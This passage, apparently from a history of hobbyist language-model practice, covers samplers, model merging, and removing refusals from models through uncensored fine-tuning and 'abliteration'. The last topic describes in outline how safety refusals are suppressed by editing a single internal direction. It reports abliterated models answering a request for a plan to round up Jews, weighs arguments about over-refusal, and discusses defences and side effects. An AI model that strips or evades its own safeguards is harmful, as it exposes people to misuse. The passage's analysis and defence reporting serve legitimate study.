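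Newer samplers also try to stop temperature from affecting the cut-off. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose raw scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between scores and their standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens. Nguyen and colleagues report that its developers have also reproduced min-p's advantage at medium and high temperatures.

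*Min-k Sampling* (2026) presents another sampler of this kind, which searches for a sharp drop in the ranked scores. In 200 comparisons by human judges, Min-k won 75, Top-nσ won 67 and 58 were ties. If the judges had no preference, the 142 comparisons that weren't ties would split at least that unevenly more than half the time. The judges' agreement with one another was only slight to fair. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that well-tuned samplers perform about equally, and that has held up so far, at least for prose quality.

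### DRY and XTC

Two other samplers from the same circles address problems that a cut-off cannot solve. Both are by the developer p-e-w, who later wrote a tool for removing refusals.

DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", targets word-for-word repetition. Older repetition penalties lower the score of every token that has already appeared, including commas and the characters' names. DRY instead checks whether the latest tokens match an earlier passage, and penalises only the token that would continue the match. The penalty is

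*m* × *b*^(*n* − *a*),

where *n* is the length of the match, *a* is the length the user allows before the penalty starts to grow, and *m* and *b* control its strength. With *m* = 0.8, *b* = 1.75 and *a* = 2, a two-token match makes the next token about half as likely relative to the others. A five-token match makes it about 73 times less likely. A character can therefore keep using a name without repeating the same sentence about the moonlight.

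XTC, short for "exclude top choices", is meant to make writing less predictable by removing likely tokens. Samplers such as top-p and min-p instead remove unlikely tokens to make text more coherent, as p-e-w (2024) explains in *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)*. When several tokens have a probability above a chosen threshold, XTC discards all of them except the least likely. It does this only some of the time, at a rate the user sets.

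XTC avoids the obvious word only where the model has another reasonable one, as Nguyen and colleagues' two examples show. After "The battle that ensued", the model gives "was" a probability of 70.3%, "lasted" 9.5%, "between" 6.2% and "left" 4.5%. With a threshold of 5%, XTC would remove "was" and "lasted", making "between" the most likely choice. In the rainbow sentence at a temperature of 1, XTC would change nothing because only "light" is above the threshold.

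p-e-w proposed XTC on 18 August 2024 for text-generation-webui, a program popular with home users, which added it six weeks later. Both samplers have stayed closer to the hobby than min-p. The *llm sampling parameters guide* compares three programs for running models locally, and all three offer min-p. Only llama.cpp fully supports DRY and XTC, and Ollama supports neither.

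## Merging models, from hobby practice to laboratory tool, 2023 to 2026

Merging combines the parameters or layers of existing models into a new model, without any training. Anyone with an ordinary computer and enough disk space can do it, and in 2023 hobbyists, many of them role-players, published large numbers of merged models. Laboratories now merge models too, but they seem to have learned the technique mostly from academic papers.

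### Averaging, adding and stacking

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the parameters of the models, the merged model has the parameters

θ = Σ *w*ᵢθᵢ,

where the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. The program repeats this calculation for every parameter. Suppose that one parameter is 0.10 in a base model, and that two people fine-tune the model separately. One fine-tune raises the parameter to 0.30 and the other lowers it to 0.00. An equal average gives

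0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.00 = 0.15.

Task arithmetic starts from the base model and adds each fine-tune's difference from it:

θ = θ_base + λ Σ (θᵢ − θ_base).

The factor λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, the same parameter becomes

0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20.

With λ = 0.5 it becomes 0.15 again, so averaging two models equally is the same as task arithmetic at half strength. Full strength keeps more of what each fine-tune learned, but the changes can conflict, as they do here.

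A refinement called TIES is meant to reduce such conflicts. It drops the smallest changes, and where the remaining ones point in opposite directions, it keeps only those in the dominant direction. In the example, it would keep the increase of 0.20 and drop the decrease of 0.10. Another popular method, SLERP, blends two models along a curve instead of a straight line.

Layer stacking leaves the parameters alone and builds a larger model. A language model passes its calculations through a series of layers, and stacking makes a longer series by alternating blocks of layers from two models. Hobbyists call the result a "frankenmerge". One example, *miquliz 120b GGUF*, lists 137 layers made from two models of 70 billion parameters, which have 80 layers each. The size follows from the number of layers:

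70 billion × 137 ÷ 80 ≈ 120 billion.

Each original model has only 80 layers, so at least 57 of the merged model's 137 layers repeat a stage of processing that an earlier layer has done.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

Averaging two models that different companies trained from scratch would normally produce nonsense, even if both had the same design. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey from the Chinese company Tencent, explain that the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. For example, one network might have a unit for questions followed by a unit for the past tense, while another has the same two units in reverse order. Both work equally well, but in their average each unit responds half to questions and half to the past tense, so the averaged network can't tell them apart. A layer of only 10 units has 3,628,800 possible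 orders, and real layers have thousands of units.

Fine-tuning doesn't shuffle the units. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 therefore keep nearly all their units in the same places, and their parameters stay close together. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much averaging two models can hurt. The average's loss, or prediction error, exceeds the mean loss of the two models by at most

(*L* ÷ 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

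where *L* measures how sharply the loss can curve and the last term is the squared distance between the models. If two models are ten times closer together, the limit is 100 times lower.

This explains why merging related models need not produce a broken one, but a merged model can also be better than the models it was made from. Suppose the ideal value of the parameter in the example were 0.14. The fine-tunes would miss it by 0.16 and 0.14, in opposite directions, while their average would miss it by only 0.01. If both had been too high, averaging would have helped much less. In practice nobody knows the ideal values, so people have to make a merge and test it. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) still describes the reasons for merging's success as "poorly understood".

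### MythoMax, Toppy and Goliath

Merging first became a mass hobby among people making pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion, who were blending versions of it by September 2022, often to get a particular anime style. Role-players had a similar reason to merge language models. One fine-tune might follow instructions well and another write better prose, but few people could afford to train a model that did both.

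MythoMax, which the pseudonymous hobbyist Gryphe published on 10 August 2023, was an early success. It has 13 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it fits on a gaming graphics card. According to *MythoMax L2 13b* (2023), a listing by the model-hosting company Featherless, Gryphe combined MythoLogic-L2, for its understanding, with Huginn, for its writing. Gryphe varied the proportions across the network, on the theory that some parts matter more for reading the prompt and others for producing the reply. MythoLogic-L2 seems to have been a merge itself, since Rickard's *Model Merge* (2023) lists MythoMax's ingredients as Hermes, Chronos, Airoboros and Huginn.

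Other role-play developers soon tried to improve on MythoMax. The Pygmalion team worked with Gryphe to merge it with their own new model. Their description of the result, *Mythalion 13B*, reports that testers thought it "seems to outperform MythoMax" in role-play and chat. Another hobbyist, Undi95, tried to recreate MythoMax from newer components. Gryphe later made MythoMist with the unusually specific aim of using fewer of the stock words that ChatGPT's role-play had spread, such as "ministrations".

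Toppy, also by Undi95, has 7 billion parameters and was merged using task arithmetic. OpenRouter lists five ingredients. Two are general chat models, one of them from Hugging Face's own researchers. The other three supplied fiction and role-play. They include an add-on named after the Marquis de Sade's *The 120 Days of Sodom* and a fine-tune whose name refers to PIPPA, the dataset of Character.AI chats that users donated to Pygmalion. Those users therefore probably contributed to a model made by someone they had never heard of. OpenRouter labels Toppy "uncensored". Merges make up only a small share of the models whose refusals have been removed.

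In November 2023, alpindale released Goliath 120B, a stacked model that alternates layers from Xwin and Euryale, two fine-tunes of Llama 2 70B. According to the model's documentation, *Goliath 120B*, the first and last layers come mainly from Xwin, so alpindale expected the prompt format used with Xwin to work best. The documentation also links to smaller, quantised copies by two redistributors. Few people could have run the original, which needs 240 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. At 3 bits it needs 45 GB, which just fits on two 24 GB gaming cards.

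Some role-players called Goliath the best model they had used, but noticed that it made more spelling mistakes than other models, which was odd for its size. *Frankenmerges are actually kind of great*, by SomeOddCodeGuy, describes a similar trade-off. The user wanted a model for work that could infer what a request left unsaid, and found that role-players had solved the problem by "throwing MORE model at" it. In the user's experience, stacked models lost some knowledge and problem-solving ability but understood intentions much better. The user considered Goliath the best of them, but found that miquliz, which Goliath had inspired, "didn't really work too well".

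These were personal impressions of a model that most hobbyists couldn't run. The home-made role-play tests in *Sib's LLM RP Tests* left out every model above 13 billion parameters because the graphics card ran out of memory. Hosted access to Goliath was expensive. At one point OpenRouter charged $9.375 per million tokens for it and $0.07 for the standard version of Toppy. Goliath handled 5.01 million tokens on the service that week, about $47 worth, while the recreation of MythoMax handled about four times as many. Even so, Goliath stayed available there for about two and a half years. No provider has offered it since 30 May 2026, according to OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B*.

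### MergeKit and the older research

Toppy and Goliath both depended on MergeKit, a free program by Charles Goddard. The user lists the models, the method and the proportions in a short text file. MergeKit loads only the parameters it needs at each step, so a laptop without a graphics card can merge models far larger than it could run. The text files also made merges easy to copy, since anyone could take a published file, replace one of the models and release the result under a new name.

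By 2024 Arcee, a firm in Florida, was backing MergeKit. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), writing as Arcee employees in *Arcee's MergeKit*, say that people had used the program to merge thousands of models. They present layer stacking as one of two methods that MergeKit introduced. Most of its other methods came from published research.

Averaging parameters is much older than the hobby. In an early 2024 essay, Nathan Lambert and Jacob Morrison, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, trace it to a 1988 statistics paper that averaged the successive results of a noisy calculation to get a steadier answer. In 2018 researchers averaged the successive states of a neural network in training. Matena and Raffel's Fisher-weighted averaging, from 2021, weights each model's value for a parameter by how much that model depends on it. If the first fine-tune in the example relied on the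 parameter three times as heavily as the second, the merged value would be 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225 instead of 0.15. A 2022 paper on "model soups" averaged image models fine-tuned with different settings, and the result set a new record on a standard image-recognition test.

The hobbyists took up newer academic methods quickly. The TIES paper came out in June 2023, and less than six months later, on 16 November, Rickard reported that MergeKit already offered the method. Task arithmetic, published in late 2022, reached Toppy in less than a year.

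The hobbyists added a huge amount of trial and error. In November 2023 Rickard described merging as the work of "hackers, not researchers or big corporations", and wondered whether it would ever be useful at the cutting edge. Lambert and Morrison were amused and impressed by what they found, much of it on Hugging Face pages devoted to anime girlfriends. They contrast laboratories, where a few people need enormous resources, with the internet, where millions will press a button to see what comes out. One tutorial for MergeKit recommended loading each model and asking it what its strengths were.

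Lambert and Morrison also quote a less flattering explanation from Reddit: "People do model merges because it's easy." The commenter, who was talking about image models, thought 90% of merges had become impossible to tell apart and considered the people training new models the real heroes. A merge can only rearrange models that others have already trained, so the hobby depended on a supply of good fine-tunes.

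Hobbyists popularised averaging and task arithmetic among users of open-weight language models, but they did not originate either method. Layer stacking is the only method they can reasonably claim to have originated. Two companies quickly adopted it. Goddard and colleagues report that the Korean firm Upstage used stacking as the first step in making SOLAR-10.7B, and that the Chinese firm 01.AI did the same for Yi-9B. Both companies then trained their enlarged models further, unlike the makers of Goliath and miquliz.

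### What testing showed

Song and Zheng report that merged models reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models. A high rank is weaker evidence of a merge's quality than of an ordinary fine-tune's, because merging takes so little computation that people can try hundreds of merges and publish the one with the best score. If 100 merges are equally good and each score has an independent random error of about half a point, the best score will typically be about 1.25 points above the merge's true level by luck.

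Another problem is test contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. A merge can inherit it from any of the models it combines without its maker knowing. NeuralBeagle14-7B, which Lambert and Morrison single out as extremely strong for its size, combined 14 sets of weights. Ruling out contamination would require checking the training data behind all 14, and hobbyists often published little about theirs. It is therefore hard to say how much of the merges' leaderboard success was real.

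Some large gains are also less impressive than they look. A widely cited experiment raised the score of WizardLM, a general chat model, on the GSM8K maths problems from 2.2 to 66.3 by merging it with WizardMath, which had been trained for exactly this kind of problem. The result shows that a skill can survive a merge, which is useful, but not that merging improves the skill.

In a small experiment, Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron, a medical model, with Meta's Llama 2 chat model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two medical tests and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

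| Model | USMLE (medical) | MedMCQA (medical) | MMLU (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 35.9 | 35.5 | 46.4 |
| Meditron | 38.4 | 24.1 | 33.1 |
| Weighted average | 39.1 | 36.7 | 48.4 |
| SLERP | 39.2 | 36.9 | 48.0 |
| TIES | 38.7 | 32.3 | 45.0 |
| TIES with random dropping | 36.4 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

The weighted average and SLERP beat both source models on all three tests, and the differences between the two methods are too small to matter. The more elaborate methods did worse. Goddard and colleagues write that every merge outperformed Meditron on the medical tests, but their own figures for the last method contradict this.

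A much larger study, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025), merged public fine-tunes of the sort hobbyists find on Hugging Face. The researchers took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and 12 fine-tunes of each. They merged between 2 and 12 of these at a time, with up to 15 different selections for each number, and ran 16 standard tests. Of the six methods, only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than the base and all its fine-tunes, and the average gain was generally below 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model, partly because the settings, which were the best the researchers had found in earlier trials, added only a tenth of the combined changes.

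The study measured accuracy, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so its results don't show whether a merge writes better role-play dialogue. They do suggest that combining a dozen arbitrary fine-tunes is unlikely to produce a much more capable model. Hobbyists who chose three or four models for a particular style were attempting something easier.

The evidence for stacking is weaker still. Goliath's documentation listed benchmark results as "coming soon". Its 120 billion parameters were all copied from two smaller models, so it held no more information than they did, yet it needed about 70% more computation per token than either. An earlier stacked model from August 2023, Frankenllama, was meant to replace a mid-sized Llama 2 that Meta had not released. Lambert and Morrison say it "isn't great" but some fine-tuning can rescue it. The extra layers might still help a model interpret a prompt,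 as SomeOddCodeGuy suspected. A blind comparison of Goliath with Xwin and Euryale on the same stories would have been a good test, but hobbyists relied on impressions, perhaps because of the cost of running all three.

### Merging in the laboratories

Laboratories often merge successive versions of one model, such as the checkpoints (copies of the parameters) that a developer saves regularly during pretraining. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed team, reports on averaging these checkpoints in models with up to 200 billion parameters. According to the paper, the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, mention merging during pretraining but give no details.

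The benefit depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. While the rate is high, the parameters jump around a good solution without settling on it. Developers normally lower the rate near the end of training so that the model settles, which takes a lot of further training. The ByteDance team found that averaging about ten checkpoints from the high-rate stage had much the same effect with almost no extra computation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 100 billion parameters improved from 54.3% to 61.6%, or 12 more problems solved. The team uses such averages mainly to predict how good a model will be once it settles. After a small model's training collapsed, they also restarted it from an average of earlier checkpoints, and it recovered.

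The team mostly weighted the checkpoints equally, because the choice of weights made little difference late in training. *Extra-Merge* (2026), which tries to improve on the method, uses this equal average as its baseline.

Averaging checkpoints helps less once the learning rate is low, because the checkpoints are then nearly identical. This may be why *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) chose an unmerged checkpoint as its main release after testing 22 merges of checkpoints from the final stage of training, when the rate was falling.

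Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, merges models in a way that is closer to hobby practice. *Command A*, its 2025 report on the model of that name, describes how separate teams started from the same model and trained experts in areas such as programming, languages and safety. The report calls merging these experts a core feature of the model's training. Each team could work at its own pace, and the company could rebalance the finished model by changing how much each expert counted in the average.

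Cohere's developers tried SLERP and a form of task arithmetic but found no significant improvement over a weighted average. Like Gryphe, they chose the weights largely by trial and error, though they were guided by about 500 measurements. Raising an expert's weight usually improved the merged model in that expert's field, but the harm to its performance in other fields was hard to predict. Some experts worked poorly together just because their training examples were formatted slightly differently. Cohere trained the model further after merging to fix such problems.

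*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's in-house model that was also made by merging. Its developers trained three experts separately and combined them with SLERP, because each expert had become noticeably worse at general tasks. They tried training the merged model further, as Cohere had done, but dropped this step because it brought no improvement.

By late 2026 merging was often only the first step. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou or at universities, reports that leading developers now tend to combine specialists by distillation. The new model generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the specialist in each field assigns to possible next tokens. Liang and colleagues compared this with merging, using six specialists that had been trained for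 a long time and had moved far from the model they all started from.

| Model | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor | 70.10 | 0% |
| Equal average | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.42 | 37.1% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Merging, then distillation | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Each specialist in its own field | 73.67 | 100% |

Merging alone lost more than half of what the specialists had learned. Liang and colleagues note that earlier studies got better results from merging specialists that had stayed close to their ancestor, which fits the limit that distance between models places on merging. The equal average was still the best starting point for distillation. Its predictions already resembled the teachers', so it could learn more from them. In general reasoning, for example, the average overlap between the student's and teacher's 32 most likely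 next tokens rose from 68.8% to 75.3%. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) also merges first and then distills, using five specialists in tasks such as reading text in images and operating a computer screen.

The laboratories' methods resemble the hobbyists', but there is little sign that the laboratories got them from the hobbyists. ByteDance's team and Cohere cite the academic work on averaging, and both had practical reasons to try it that were unrelated to role-play. The hobby's clearest contribution to professional work is its software. Hitit and colleagues made their merges with MergeKit, the program hobbyists had used to make Toppy and Goliath.

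## Removing refusals, from filtered training data to a finding in safety research, 2023 to 2024

PygmalionAI and kaiokendev built their role-play models on LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023 and offered only to researchers, government officials and members of civil society who applied for access. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody leaked the model on the forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests.

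Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that a user called llamanon leaked two versions of Meta's LLaMA model, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, in 4chan's "AI Chatbot General", a thread where people tested how well new chatbots could role-play. The post used a torrent, which lets users download a file from one another, so Meta had no central copy to take down. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page for LLaMA, supposedly to save bandwidth.

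Some security researchers expected people to misuse the leaked model. *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (The Verge, 2023) quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Meta said it would not give up its open research, according to Fortune (2023).

### Training without refusals

The leaked LLaMA was a base model. People fine-tuned it on example questions and answers to turn it into an assistant, and many took the answers from ChatGPT, which could produce thousands cheaply. ChatGPT had declined some of the questions, so the new models learned to decline as well.

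In 2023 the developer Eric Hartford removed the refusals from the training examples for two of these assistants, WizardLM and Wizard-Vicuna, and trained new versions that he labelled "uncensored". By 2 July, four months after the leak, they were well enough known for The New York Times to cover the dispute over such models in *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023).

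Hartford avoided adding refusals to LLaMA rather than removing them, since LLaMA had none. Pygmalion 7B's makers had done much the same, though they mainly wanted good role-play. Hartford's models are the best-known early examples of deliberately leaving refusals out. Hobbyists probably originated the practice, but it is obvious enough that others may have done it privately.

A model made this way was only as good as the examples its maker could collect, and anyone who started from a base model lost all of the original developer's post-training. This loss grew as companies began releasing better assistants. Hobbyists could fine-tune those assistants instead, but that still took training data and a fairly powerful computer.

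### The makers' reasons and the replies

Hartford made his case in a blog post called "Uncensored Models". The reason closest to role-players' concerns was fiction. A novelist may need a murderer to talk like one, and an assistant that refuses to write those lines is of little use. The complaint about unnecessary refusals has held up, since current open-weight models still make them. It is a better argument for making refusals more accurate than for removing them all, but hobbyists in 2023 had no practical way to improve a model's judgement about when to refuse, while they could produce a model that didn't refuse.

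He also argued that people should decide what their own computers do. "This is about ownership and control," he wrote, a line that Hot Air's opinion piece *The "threat" of unmoderated chatbots* (2023) quotes from the Times. AI Dungeon's players had felt much the same way when a company began reading their stories. The principle is easiest to accept when only the owner sees the output. It is a weaker justification for publishing the model, because the publisher then chooses for people who will never use it but may receive spam it generates.

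A third argument was cultural. Refusal training reflects the values of the companies that do it, most of them American at the time, and Hartford thought that people elsewhere, or with other politics, should be able to choose differently. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some independent support for the idea that refusals are culturally uneven. It examined how often models wrongly decline to rewrite hateful sentences in inoffensive language, a task meant to reduce harm. Models declined far more often in Spanish than in Chinese. Sentence length did not explain the refusals, and the paper suggests that slang and idioms did. But it interprets the low Chinese rate as a sign that the models were missing toxic content, so models may need more caution in some languages.

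Leaving out refusals does not make a model neutral. A reporter for 404 Media asked several models for a plan to round up all the Jews in the United States. ChatGPT declined. Dolphin, another of Hartford's models, first explained what was wrong with the question, but when the reporter pressed for details, it suggested which government agencies would need to cooperate. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored suggested picking up "undocumented individuals" at work and sending them to detention facilities. That answer contains political assumptions that nobody chose and that the model presumably absorbed from its training text. Dolphin's first response shows that a model can still object to a request even when its maker has tried to leave out refusals.

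The last reason was research. People who test security systems or study how models behave need a model that will produce the material they are testing against. Developers who want to add their own safeguards may also prefer a model without existing ones.

Critics replied mainly that misuse was foreseeable. The First Amendment Coalition's summary of the Times article lists fears about child sexual abuse material, hate and lies. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, warned in the article that someone could easily retrain an uncensored chatbot to push a particular story in endless variations that sound like real people. The 404 Media test shows only that the models did not refuse. Models of 7 billion parameters could provide little information that a search engine could not find, so in 2023 the more realistic danger was a large volume of cheap text, as Ladish and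 Marcus both predicted.

Critics also objected to releasing such a model to everyone at once. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes this argument about today's models in an article by Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks this is different from distributing the result to anyone who wants it. The disagreement is therefore about how many people would misuse a ready-made model but would not make one themselves, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

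Hartford gave the opposing view some space in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. He had GPT-4 write the case against him because he expected it to be more civil than his human critics. He concluded that both sides "have validity" but that his own argument was stronger "and, of course, correct".

### A finding about refusal, and the name hobbyists gave it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single internal feature, and that suppressing it stopped most refusals.

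A feature in this sense is a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to something people can recognise. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It came from a group that Neel Nanda supervised in a training programme for new safety researchers. The project began as an attempt to trace the whole mechanism behind refusal. When that proved difficult, Andy Arditi used some of the partial results to try switching refusal off. Researchers had already been changing models' behaviour by strengthening or weakening internal features since at least 2023, and Nanda considered it standard wisdom that a concept often corresponds to a single feature.

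The researchers posted a preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on 27 April 2024. Some colleagues were unimpressed by its practical value, and one doubted that anyone who compared the options fairly would choose this method over careful fine-tuning.

Hobbyists chose the method anyway. One, known as FailSpy, turned the finding into a software library and seems to have coined the name "abliteration", a blend of "ablate", the researchers' word for removing a feature, and "obliterate". The name distinguished the new models from "uncensored" ones like Hartford's. A guide by Maxime Labonne then did much to popularise the name and the method. Hugging Face dates it to 13 June, 47 days after the researchers' preview. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, appeared on 17 June, four days after the guide.

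Position compression and min-p started with hobbyists and reached researchers later. The idea behind abliteration instead passed from AI safety researchers to people who wanted fewer safeguards. Hobbyists had adopted academic methods before, notably for merging, but more slowly. The inventors of those methods had wanted people to use them, whereas Arditi and colleagues were trying to explain refusal. By the test used for the earlier techniques, hobbyists popularised abliteration but did not originate it. It is unclear how much role-players contributed to its popularity, since the same models also appeal to programmers, security testers and people who simply dislike being refused.

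Abliteration spread quickly largely because it needs no further training, and so takes less computing power than fine-tuning. It also keeps most of the developer's post-training, so a hobbyist could take a company's finished assistant, still skilled at following instructions, and change mainly its willingness to answer. The project's supervisor later admitted not knowing exactly why people preferred it to fine-tuning, but thought its popularity showed it was better in some respect. Its popularity is reasonable evidence that the method is convenient but, as with min-p, not that the resulting models are good.

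According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that a family of related features can control refusal, where Arditi and colleagues had identified one. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model that has been tricked into answering may therefore still represent the request as harmful. Their result does not establish whether this also holds after abliteration. If it does, the edited model can still recognise a harmful request but no longer refuses it.

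### Whether the researchers should have published

Arditi and colleagues argued in the paper that people already knew how to remove refusals by fine-tuning, so a simpler method lowered the barrier slightly without changing the overall danger of open-weight models. The project's supervisor had similarly reasoned that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one, and that one such person could supply everyone else.

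The supervisor has since admitted misjudging the demand. According to a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, carried by the radio station WYSU (2026), Hugging Face had about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, when they outnumbered models whose safeguards people had removed in other ways. The ease of abliteration evidently mattered a great deal to people with little money or computing power. The supervisor still thinks that open models without refusals would have been available anyway, and this is hard to dispute because Hartford had published some a year earlier.

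The number of models also exaggerates the paper's effect. Many are versions of the same few originals, and a person who wants an answer needs only one that works. A better measure of the harm would be how much more capable the best refusal-removed model was at any time than it would have been without the paper. By that measure the paper probably did make a difference, because it let hobbyists keep up with each new release more easily than they could by retraining a base model. This matters more as the releases improve. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

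The paper has more than 400 citations, and for a while newcomers often mentioned it when the supervisor asked what had drawn them to interpretability. Researchers could check the result for themselves, which is rare in a field where it can be hard to tell a real explanation from a plausible story. The paper also showed developers that the refusals they relied on could depend on something quite simple.

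Some went on to build defences, including researchers at Meta. According to *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026), a defence presented in September 2026 by Muhamed, Diab and Smith of Carnegie Mellon University cut the success rate of the standard attack on Llama 3 from 85% to 1.8%. It was less effective against an automated tool, which still succeeded in 18% of attempts. Not all of this is a benefit of publishing, since part of the work repairs a problem that the paper made more common.

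Keeping the finding secret would probably have delayed abliteration, perhaps by months or a couple of years, without preventing it. The underlying ideas were public, refusal was an obvious behaviour to test them on, and hobbyists and researchers had already independently discovered both written-out reasoning and position compression. The researchers could have published the scientific result and withheld the practical details, but this may not have achieved much, since hobbyists built their own software from the preview within weeks. Publication seems defensible, though the original argument for it, that an easier method would hardly matter, turned out to be wrong.

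Arditi is less settled, telling Stokel-Walker in November 2026, "I honestly feel a bit torn." The remark comes in a discussion of whether Hugging Face should host abliterated models, so it isn't necessarily regret about the paper.

### What removal costs a model

People who remove refusals from models often say that nothing else changes. Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup, sells a modified version of GLM-5.3 that it says keeps the original's reasoning, programming and agent abilities, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, known as p-e-w, the developer of the DRY and XTC samplers, told Stokel-Walker that removing safeguards "turns a model into an answering machine" and that this was all it did.

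*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether abliteration changes decisions unrelated to refusal. The study used two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion, and an abliterated version of each from the same hobbyist publisher. Every model played the research director of an investment fund. It read reports and a debate about a company on the Warsaw stock exchange, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the coming weeks. It also rated its confidence from 0 to 1 and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision.

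There were 60 companies and 18 weeks, and each model answered every case five times:

60 × 18 × 5 = 5,400 decisions per model,

or 21,600 in all. Share prices over such short periods are close to unpredictable, so a consistent difference between two models suggests a difference in attitude and not in skill. The unmodified models never refused the task, which means that abliteration had no refusals to remove. The table shows how the abliterated versions differed from the originals.

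| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| The same, in weeks when the market rose | +13.8 points | +5.9 points |
| The same, in weeks when it fell | +9.0 points | +10.3 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |

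Both abliterated models were more optimistic than the originals, in good weeks and bad. Fafuła had registered this as the main prediction before collecting the data, and the uncertainty ranges, 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen, are well above zero. The optimism did not make the models better investors. The results on doubt are weaker evidence, because Fafuła chose which words to count only after the run. Another registered prediction, that abliteration would reduce the number of low-confidence answers, failed because hardly any model gave answers below the threshold.

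Fafuła argues that an abliterated model isn't simply saying what it had been holding back, because the task contained nothing to hold back and because confidence moved in opposite directions in the two models. The second reason is less persuasive because Gemma's average confidence barely moved, although the share of its answers with confidence at 0.60 or below rose from 16% to 30%.

The study shows that these two modified models behave differently from their originals, but the reason is less clear. The uncertainty ranges account for variation between weeks, but not between ways of abliterating a model. The publisher has not fully disclosed its procedure and may have treated Gemma and Qwen differently. The study also did not test an unrelated edit of similar size, which might have disturbed the models just as much. Fafuła acknowledges that the test covered only one role in one language, Polish,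 and that the optimism may be part of a more general tendency to be positive or agreeable.

Some side effects may come from careless packaging of the model files. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the results and reran the model with the correct template. An earlier pilot had gone wrong because the two versions of a model had been quantised with different software, and the clean test overturned its main finding. Ordinary users seldom check for such faults, so they could easily miss them or blame them on abliteration.

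A benchmark test from June 2026 measured ability rather than attitude. It compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with an abliterated version, downloaded about 216,000 times, from the publisher that had also made Fafuła's models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score slipped from 84.4% to 83.8%, which may be chance. The loss was larger on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, such as the belief that juice fasts detoxify the body. When the model had to choose the single best answer, its score fell from 40.3% to 34.5%, or from 329 correct answers to 282 out of 817. If chance affected the two scores independently, it would typically produce a difference of about 2.4 points, less than half of the 5.8 observed.

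Arditi and colleagues had also found that scores fell more on TruthfulQA than on other benchmarks, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to this publisher, even though the publisher describes its own method as crude. Correct answers on TruthfulQA often deny the premise or say that there is no evidence, and one possible explanation is that this is close enough to refusing for the edit to affect them. Another possibility is that abliteration makes a model more inclined to agree with whatever it reads, which would also fit the optimism about Polish shares. Neither test was designed to distinguish between these explanations.

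The makers' claims are therefore roughly right about general knowledge, but wrong if they mean that only refusals change. A half-point drop on MMLU would not bother most users. Neither test measured programming or work as an agent, where the startup makes its strongest claims. People who rely on an abliterated model for advice have more reason to worry, because it may be more willing to endorse a popular myth or a bad investment.

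Role-players would find it more useful to test whether a character can still refuse, because a story is dull if a guard opens the gate for anyone who asks. Benchmarks of general knowledge and truthfulness would not detect this problem.

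## How refusal-removed models are made, copied and sold, 2025 to 2026

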